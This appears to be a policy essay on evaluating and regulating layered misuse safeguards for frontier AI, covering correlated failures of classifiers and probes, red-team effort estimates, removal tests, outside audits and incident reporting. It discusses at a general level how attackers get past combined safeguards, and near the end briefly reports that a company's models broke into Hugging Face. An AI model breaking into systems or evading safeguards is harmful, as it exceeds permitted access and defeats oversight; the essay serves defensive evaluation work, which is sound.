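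The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) sets out five steps in which developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they are sufficient, plan how to reassess them after release, and justify why the evidence and plan are enough. Stating the requirement first leads developers to judge safeguards against it, rather than by a long list of layers that can look impressive without meeting any requirement.

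Arguments for a package are often weak where they infer its performance from evidence about its components. Suppose a company's requirement is that no more than one in 1,000 dangerous requests (0.1%) gets a useful answer. Its classifier misses 2% of dangerous requests and its probe misses 4%. Multiplying these rates, which assumes the misses are independent, gives 0.08%, which meets the requirement. But if the correlation φ between the misses is only 0.1, about 0.35% of dangerous requests get past both, more than three times the limit.

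Multiplication is at least easy to spot. The same assumption can enter a safety case in words:

| Claim about the package | Evidence offered | Unstated assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Only 0.08% of requests get past both safeguards | Separate miss rates of 2% and 4% | The misses are unrelated |
| An attacker would need 40 hours | Testers took 20 hours to beat each safeguard | No single trick beats both |
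| Monitoring will catch 90% of successful attacks | It caught 90% of a recorded sample | Attacks that evade the safeguards are no harder to notice |

A reviewer could ask for three figures: the miss rate expected if the safeguards fail independently, the worst-case rate, and the rate measured on the assembled package. For two safeguards that only admit or block, the worst case is the lower of their individual miss rates, here 2%. If the company has no measured rate, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 2%. To support a limit of one miss in 1,000 directly, the company would need to run about 3,000 attacks on the full package without any getting through.

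*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, including researchers from the institute, describes a hypothetical developer that tests its safeguards together instead of combining their separate miss rates. The developer pays people to attack the safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to evade them. It then uses a model to estimate how much misuse the required effort would prevent. The second step depends heavily on guesses about attackers' motives and skills, but the first would reveal a weakness shared by two safeguards, because the attackers would succeed quickly.

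An unstated assumption could also become a legal problem under the RAISE Act, which forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless those statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that advertised "four independent layers" without measuring their overlap might struggle to show that the claim was reasonable, though no court has considered the question.

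### Five regulatory options

Regulators could go beyond the current rules in several ways.

| Option | What the regulator finds out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| List of required controls | Whether each control is present | Useless or outdated controls remain |
| Performance threshold for the package | Residual rate and false refusals on a common test | Someone has to build the test and keep renewing it |
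| Disclosure of removal tests | What each control adds to the others | More testing, and a leak would help attackers |
| Outside testing of the assembled system | Whether skilled strangers can get past it | Time, access and scarce expertise |
| Staggered introduction with incident monitoring | Whether incidents fall in real use | Slow, and some users wait for protection |

The EU code already lists required controls, mainly for security, such as multi-factor authentication and encryption of stored models. A company may replace a listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective. For safety controls such as filters and refusal training, the code gives only examples. This division is sensible because encryption is well understood, while safety controls may need to change quickly. Anthropic, for example, had to build a new classifier within weeks of releasing Fable 5.

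New York may move further towards listing specific safeguards that developers must have. Governor Kathy Hochul said in September 2026 that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A way to stop a model is a good candidate for a fixed requirement, because an inspector can test it in minutes and its value does not depend on which attacks are currently common.

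The usual objection to a list of required controls is that it becomes hard to change. Early goal-directed therapy stayed in sepsis guidelines for about a decade before large trials tested it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favors mandated transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Regulators could address this by giving each required control an expiry date and letting companies substitute something at least as good. That helps only if regulators can judge whether a substitute is as good, which again requires testing the package.

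A regulator that sets a threshold for the whole package lets the developer choose the components. Testing the package as a whole also captures any interference between them. The regulator would need to limit false refusals as well, or a package could pass by refusing everything. Neither the EU's safety chapter nor New York's list requires developers to report false refusals.

Gaming is a serious problem for thresholds, and the SEP-1 experience suggests how it might start even without dishonesty. *Improving CMS SEP-1 Sepsis Bundle Compliance With Additional Documentation Measures* (Nassem, 2025) describes a hospital that wanted to raise its compliance from 57% to at least 69%. Electronic order sets and education sheets did not raise it enough, so staff had to fill in a paper form. The form may have reminded them to treat patients properly or merely improved the records, and there is no way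 to tell which from a compliance score. The stakes are rising because CMS has been moving from paying hospitals for reporting to paying them for performance.

An AI developer could similarly train a classifier on the attacks in the official test. A regulator can limit this by keeping part of the test secret, replacing attacks regularly and comparing results on old and new ones. A large gap would suggest that the developer had fitted the package to the test. But secrecy also makes it harder for a company that fails to check whether the test was fair.

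Even when a developer tests a package honestly, a pass may not show how much the package depends on one control. For example, a package that relied mainly on Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard could pass in January and fail in March, after attackers had changed their methods. Removal tests would reveal this dependence to the regulator, and any developer following the test plan described earlier would already have the results.

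Those results would help attackers if they became public, but the regulator needs them more than the public does, and the legal channels for private disclosure mostly exist. Under the EU code, the AI Office receives nearly complete reports, while the public sees summaries without details that would weaken the safeguards. In New York, developers may redact published documents for public safety but must explain the redaction and keep the original information for five years. A regulator that collected the results would itself become a target for hackers, so inspecting them on the company's premises might be better.

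Regulators should not require each control to pass a removal test. If companies had to show that every control catches something the others miss, they would remove useful backups. They could also weaken other controls to make a favoured one look essential. They would have less reason to do either if they only had to disclose the test results.

Outside testing also addresses the weakness that companies choose their own attacks and grade their own results. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts and found that, depending on the risk, 62% to 87% agreed that independent audits of models before release would reduce it, while 98% thought such audits technically feasible. These figures reflect opinion rather than a measured effect, but the agreement is unusually strong.

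The EU code requires outside evaluators unless the company's model is similar to one already judged safe or the company has tried and failed to find anyone qualified. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators also get access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. With that version and the finished product, they can compare the full package with having no controls. If they could also switch individual safeguards on and off, they could compare the package with its best component. Allowing this would be a small addition to the code and probably the easiest way to fill its largest gap.

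A new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced systems independently and help New York review developers' frameworks, according to 張. It is meant to draw on more than 80 researchers across the state, but their number will matter less than whether they get full access to commercial safeguards.

Staggered introduction is the only option that measures what happens in ordinary use. A company could give a new package to randomly chosen groups of customers at different dates, as REDUCCTION did with dialysis services. The regulator could then compare misuse and false refusals between groups that have the package and groups still waiting for it. The method suits common harms such as attempted fraud. It does not suit catastrophic harms, because they are too rare to count and an attacker could open an account in a group without the new safeguards.

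The comparison also depends on finding incidents. As with blood cultures in English hospitals, a package that includes better monitoring may appear to cause more misuse because it detects more. A regulator therefore needs every group to be monitored with the same detection methods, and needs the company to report incidents promptly. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped to lead its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned from a corporate blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Under the code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. Once it has traced the cause, it must also report any safeguards that failed. If companies routinely recorded which safeguards had missed each incident, regulators could gradually build the kind of failure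 data that nuclear engineers use to estimate common-cause failures.
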